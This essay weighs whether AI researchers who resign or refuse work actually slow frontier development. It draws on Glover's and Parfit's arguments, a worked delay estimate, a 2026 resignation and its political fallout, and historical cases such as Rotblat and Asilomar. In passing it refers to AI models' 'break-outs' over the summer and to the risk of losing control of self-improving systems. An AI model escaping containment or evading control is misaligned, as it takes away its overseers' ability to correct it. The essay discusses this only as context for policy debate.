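Strauss and colleagues found signs that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite a report that DeepMind may be holding research back for competitive reasons, but add that it had also taken on the Gemini models and no longer did only research. Some of the overall decline may come from gaps in the data, since the ten conferences in Silva and Oduro's count accepted about a third more papers in 2024 than in 2023.

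A company's publications give a distorted picture of its priorities because it keeps some of its research secret. For *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, Lennart Finke classified posts and papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by their titles. He found that the share about safety was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. Readers pointed out that he had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, and that the companies publish little of their work on making language models more capable.

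If a company with 100 safety projects and 900 capabilities projects publishes 60% of its safety work and 5% of its capabilities work, the public sees 60 safety papers and 45 capabilities papers. Safety then appears to be 57% of the company's research when it is really 10%. If the company becomes more secretive and publishes only 2% of its capabilities work, safety's apparent share rises to 77%, even though the mix of projects hasn't changed.

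How a company handles the research it withholds would be better evidence of its motives than the decision to withhold it. A company that withheld research for safety reasons should be willing to show it to regulators in confidence, and to publish safety findings that reflect badly on its own products. Finke has heard from safety researchers he knows at DeepMind that getting permission to publish has become harder. This is anecdotal, but commercial caution explains it better than fear of helping someone build a dangerous model.

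### What one person's papers show

Suppose that 40% of AI researchers are seriously worried about superintelligence, and that in a given year 10% of the worried ones and 5% of the others publish a safety paper. If a researcher publishes one, the chance that they are worried rises from 40% to 57%. If they don't, it falls only to 39%. So a safety paper is modest evidence of concern, and the lack of one is almost no evidence of indifference.

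Some researchers work on topics their employers assign, and students often continue what their supervisors started. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that academics favor problems they can measure easily and publish on quickly, and that they follow the industry's lead, although they say this is largely their own impression.

Most surveys and paper counts have covered either what researchers believe or what they publish, but not both. Grace and colleagues asked conference authors about extinction but did not report whether the worried ones wrote more safety papers. Silva and Oduro classified papers without asking the authors what they believed. A study could do both by asking survey participants for permission to match their answers to their publications, then having someone who hasn't seen the answers classify the papers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*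 (2025) measures collaboration between the two fields, and its network analysis could help separate a researcher's own choices from those of their collaborators.

A survey as large as Grace and colleagues' would be big enough to detect a small difference in how often more worried and less worried researchers publish on safety. About 1,030 of their respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and about 1,680 gave a lower chance. If researchers later classified one paper from each person, and 8% of the first group's papers and 5% of the second's were about safety, the gap would be about three times its standard error. Repeating the survey every few years would help show whether people become worried before or after they move into safety research. The study would still miss much of the work of people in jobs like Coxon's, because frontier companies rarely publish it.

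## Does one researcher's refusal change anything?

Hinton said that if he hadn't done the work, somebody else would have, and he called this "the normal excuse." It is a claim about counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens when a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. A frontier company that loses a pretraining engineer hires another, so an engineer who stays apparently changes almost nothing. The excuse works only if the replacement would be about as good and if making a difference is all that matters.

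### Glover's weapons scientist

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (authorized Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, 2003). The paper begins with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. He admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he doesn't. Glover judges actions by their consequences, and he thinks the excuse is hard to answer for anyone who does. It is also uncomfortable to accept, because it would equally excuse contract killers and torturers, whose work somebody else is always willing to do.

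Sometimes people claim only that their own part is small. That claim often rests on what Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a course summary of the paper, calls a "size illusion". One donor can't end a famine, but saving one person from it still matters.

In other cases, the harm one person does to each victim really is too small to notice. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village at lunchtime, each taking one villager's plate of 100 beans. A week later they have moral doubts, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate instead. No bandit now noticeably harms anyone, but the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his share of the total harm, which equals one lunch.

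This reasoning works for harms that build up gradually, but not for elections, where a vote changes the result only if it tips the balance. AI development resembles both. Each improvement in training brings superintelligence a little nearer, but whether people lose control of it might depend on one decision about one model.

The weapons scientist makes the stronger claim that his refusal would change nothing. Asking "What if everyone did that?" doesn't refute him, because "that" means taking a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise take. If everyone did so, the outcome would be the same as if they had refused.

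Glover looks instead for side effects that the excuse leaves out. The scientist who refuses might do something useful with his time, while a rival applicant who doesn't care about usefulness probably wouldn't. His refusal might make weapons work less respectable among colleagues who know him, and he could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he took the job and secretly worked slowly, he would have to keep lying, and the habit might spread to the rest of his life. Some side effects also reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. A small party that gains votes looks more electable and so gains more, and one resignation may likewise make the next one easier.

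Glover admits that side effects aren't always enough to justify refusing. A scientist with a large family, no influence and no other offers might be right to take the weapons job. Few pretraining engineers at frontier companies are in that position.

### What people do together

Derek Parfit, another Oxford philosopher, returned to the problem in 1984. In one of his examples, four people can save 100 trapped miners by standing on a platform that raises a lift. Five people are available, and one of them could instead save ten other people alone. By joining the platform, that person could claim credit for a quarter of the rescue, or 25 lives. But the other four can save the miners without help, so it is better for that person to save the ten. Parfit thought it was a mistake to judge an act by the person's share of a joint result.

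Being easy to replace seems to support a researcher's excuse for building systems that may be uncontrollable, but it also means that a safety researcher can't claim much credit for taking a job that someone equally capable would have filled.

Parfit also argued that an act can be wrong even if it harms nobody by itself, because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Suppose two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter changed the outcome, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. They killed him together, since he would have lived if neither had fired.

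At a frontier company, the corresponding group includes both the present staff and the people who would replace them, because the work stops only if all of them refuse. An engineer who says that someone else would take the job is therefore still part of the group. But Parfit's argument is less helpful to an engineer who wants to stop and is certain that the others won't.

### Refusing whatever the effect

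Some philosophers think people may refuse such work even if refusing makes things worse. Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist with small children who opposes chemical and biological warfare. An older colleague can get him a job in weapons research, and if George turns it down, a more eager man will take it and speed up the research. George's choice is similar to Anthropic's bet, but on the scale of one job. Williams objected to any theory on which George should obviously accept. He argued that George's convictions are part of who he is, and that requiring him to set them aside whenever doing so would have better consequences is an attack on his integrity.

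Glover discusses a related view, which he names after the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn. Solzhenitsyn said in his Nobel lecture that a lie may come into the world and even dominate it, but not through him. Glover is unconvinced. In another of Williams's cases, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, but will free nineteen if a visitor shoots one. If the visitor refuses, he avoids killing anyone, but nineteen people who could have been freed die. Glover suspects that people who approve of such refusals are confusing an admirable character with a right decision.

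His objection is strong when nineteen identifiable people would live, but much weaker against a pretraining engineer who justifies staying by saying that someone else would do the job anyway. If that is true, leaving would change almost nothing, but staying also achieves almost nothing beyond earning a salary. An engineer who thinks the work is wrong therefore gives up very little good by refusing to do it.

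### Twenty-six minutes

Invented numbers show what "almost nothing" might mean. Suppose a company has 1,000 equally productive researchers and one leaves. The replacement is 90% as good, so the company loses a tenth of one researcher, or 0.01% of its research effort. Progress also depends on chips and data, so assume that it responds half in proportion, with a 1% cut in effort slowing progress by 0.5%. Over a year, the company falls behind by

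0.001 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 525,600 minutes ≈ 26 minutes

The result depends on who leaves and how easily the company can replace them.

| Who leaves | Research effort lost | Delay to a year's progress |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher, replaced at once | 0.01% | 26 minutes |
| One researcher, whose job stays empty for three months | 0.03% | 1.4 hours |
| A rare expert who does 2% of the work, with a replacement half as good | 1% | 1.8 days |
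| 100 researchers, all replaced at once | 1% | 1.8 days |
| 100 researchers, with half the jobs empty all year | 5.5% | 10 days |
| 100 researchers, none replaced | 10% | 18 days |

The expert matters as much as 100 ordinary colleagues. If the company can replace 100 people as easily as one, they achieve no more by leaving together than by leaving separately. A group gains extra power only when the company can't fill the jobs.

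A 26-minute delay may still matter more than it seems, which would make it one of Glover's size illusions. If an extra year of safety work would lower the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points, delaying the whole field by 26 minutes would lower it by 0.00025 percentage points, or about 20,000 expected deaths among 8 billion people. Someone who shares Bostrom's hopes for medicine could reply that about 3,000 people die every 26 minutes, and that superintelligence might have saved them.

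The engineer's next job may matter more than the decision to leave. Joining a rival cancels most of the effect of leaving. If the engineer instead joins a group of 100 safety researchers, and safety progress responds to effort in the same way as capabilities progress, safety research gains about 44 hours of progress over a year, 100 times what capabilities research lost. If the engineer takes the place of a candidate who was 90% as good, the gain is about four hours.

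When a researcher leaves the field, the industry can also lose more than their employer does. If Anthropic replaces the researcher by hiring from Google, Google then has a vacancy, which it may fill from a smaller company. The industry's loss is the difference between the researcher who left and the person who eventually enters the field to fill the last vacancy.

AI systems are doing more of the research. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. It also estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. If models did 26% of the work without needing people, one departure would delay the work by 19 minutes instead of 26. If they did 90%, the delay would be less than three minutes, and even 100 departures with no replacements would delay the work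 by under two days.

But Claude still works under human supervision. If its work stops when nobody directs it, each researcher who leaves also reduces the models' work by a thousandth, and the delay stays at 26 minutes. AI help would also mean more progress in those 26 minutes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the evaluator METR found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. Researchers who hope to use their bargaining power therefore have a reason to do so before the models can work without them.

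### What followed Coxon's resignation

Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, so his absence probably did little to slow the company. But his public statement reached far more people than earlier ones had, with more than 100 million views compared with 6.1 million for Leike's resignation post in 2024 and about 1 million for Sharma's in February 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

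Leike was more senior and gave a similar warning, so the message alone can't explain the difference in audience. Hubinger and other Anthropic staff publicly backed Coxon, and Lichtenberg adds that Americans had turned against data centers by then. He also suggests an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can amplify a true warning or a false one, so the size of the audience isn't evidence that Coxon was right. Audience size also depends partly on luck, and the next researcher to resign should expect an audience more like Sharma's.

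Politicians in both parties reacted quickly. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within three days. Republican representative Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session, and Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Republican Senator Ted Cruz said he had read the whole thread and found it "highly concerning", according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026). TRT Haber's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisinde yapay zekaya ilişkin endişeler nedeniyle oturumların sürdürülmesi çağrısı* reports that three House Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel the coming recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards.

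Action was slower. Solender found little urgency among the Republican leaders who controlled Congress, and a senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed a safety accord, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The accord calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee them all. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no single testing method.

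According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook". No federal law on frontier AI had followed by early December. Many Democrats had told Solender they would take up the issue in 2027 if they won a majority, and they take control of Congress in January, so the resignation may still have more political effect.

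The companies changed more than the law did. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also promised to wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to make later models more capable.

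These steps are real but modest. Amodei recommended waiting 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude might come between the start of recursive self-improvement and dangerous capabilities, in which case six waits of 14 days would add only 12 weeks. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the evaluators but says the companies haven't given them the full access that was promised. Both companies also kept releasing frontier models (*Страх от загуба на контрол*, 2026), and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

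It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. In September, Amodei said he had changed his mind because of the speed at which AI was improving itself and the attack on Hugging Face. He did not cite the resignation as a reason. More than a thousand staff had already signed the July petition, and OpenAI had slowed part of its work in August. Both companies had also paused some of their evaluations after the summer's break-outs, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) traces November's fears to a new report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own work.

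Coxon probably made politicians pay attention sooner and made it easier for Amodei to ask for a slowdown. A six-week delay is about 2,300 times as long as the 26-minute delay from quitting, so if the thread made the six-week delay even 0.05 percentage points more likely, speaking did more than quitting. This comparison favors speaking, because Anthropic delayed only one stage of one model while other research continued.

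On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon joined a protest outside its headquarters and told AFP that only political action would slow AI companies down, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). He had also changed his mind about his OpenAI shares and promised all the proceeds to AI safety organizations.

### Scientists who tried to stop

Physicists faced a similar choice in 1939. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, realized that splitting uranium atoms might release enough neutrons to start a chain reaction and make a bomb possible. He asked colleagues to keep their measurements secret from Germany. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published its results in March and April. The team told Szilard that his proposal came too late, because the American press already knew about related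 work. Within days of the April paper, German scientists alerted their government to the possibility of a bomb.

One laboratory was enough to defeat the plan for secrecy. Secrecy worked better from 1940, when American physicists set up a committee to screen papers and journals agreed to hold back sensitive ones. Fermi and Szilard's finding that pure graphite would work in a reactor stayed secret. German physicists tested impure graphite, rejected it and relied on scarce heavy water, which some historians think slowed them considerably. By then Szilard was also helping to build the bomb because he feared that Germany would get it first.

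Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project for the same reason. He left in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up its own effort, and historians often call him the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience. His departure had no visible effect on the project, which employed more than 100,000 people and tested a bomb about seven months later. Security officials had told him not to discuss his reasons with colleagues, so he couldn't start one of Glover's spirals.

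Rotblat later recalled that many colleagues who shared his doubts stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no such doubts and were content to let others decide how to use their work. His own influence came later, through the Pugwash conferences, which he helped found and which brought scientists from both sides of the Cold War together to discuss disarmament. He shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organization.

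The most successful research pause was on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, until they understood the hazards better. Researchers appear to have complied. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the work, issued its own guidelines.

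In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI, and around a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it wouldn't renew the contract, and it soon promised not to build AI for weapons. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and Google dropped the promise in 2025.

OpenAI's staff showed far more power when they forced the board to take Altman back in November 2023, though they weren't trying to slow AI development. More than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so the threat was believable and they would have lost little by leaving. A planned share sale also depended on the company surviving, so most of the staff had a financial reason to sign.

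A scientist can sometimes do more from inside the government. In Statecraft's *How to ban biological weapons*, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson recalls trying in 1963 to end the American biological weapons program from within the arms control agency. He thought he needed to persuade only the president. Little happened at first, but Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969.

### Why some refusals worked

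The successful groups asked for something specific from people who could grant it. Berg's group named the experiments it wanted researchers to postpone. Google's management could let a contract expire, and OpenAI's board could rehire Sam Altman. Szilard asked scientists in several countries to keep their work secret, but he had no way to enforce it.

The groups could also withhold something worth more than what they demanded. Maven brought Google little revenue, while the protest threatened its ability to recruit engineers, so the protesters could win with fewer than one in twenty employees. OpenAI's board risked losing almost everyone who could run the company. Berg's colleagues controlled the experiments themselves and could do other research while they waited. A frontier company that stopped trying to automate AI research would give up much more, so its staff would need far more bargaining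 power than Google's had.

Timing also mattered. Berg's group acted before the riskiest experiments were common, whereas Szilard and 69 other scientists had already helped build the atomic bomb when they signed a petition to President Truman in July 1945. The petition, which never reached him, urged him not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had been publicly offered terms and had refused to surrender.

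Only the DNA pause stopped the work everywhere, because the people who could have replaced those who refused also refused. Only a few companies can train the most capable AI models, which gives AI researchers one advantage the biologists lacked. If pretraining staff at Anthropic and OpenAI refused together, each company would have fewer people to hire from the other. If staff at just one company refused, their refusal would mostly help the competitor.

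Individuals can still make such a refusal more likely. In a passage that the writer Pablo Stafforini quotes, Glover wrote that "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less". If departures over safety become more common in 2027, particularly among people who work on capabilities, that would be evidence that each departure makes others more likely. OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers may have the opposite effect if it frightens people into silence.
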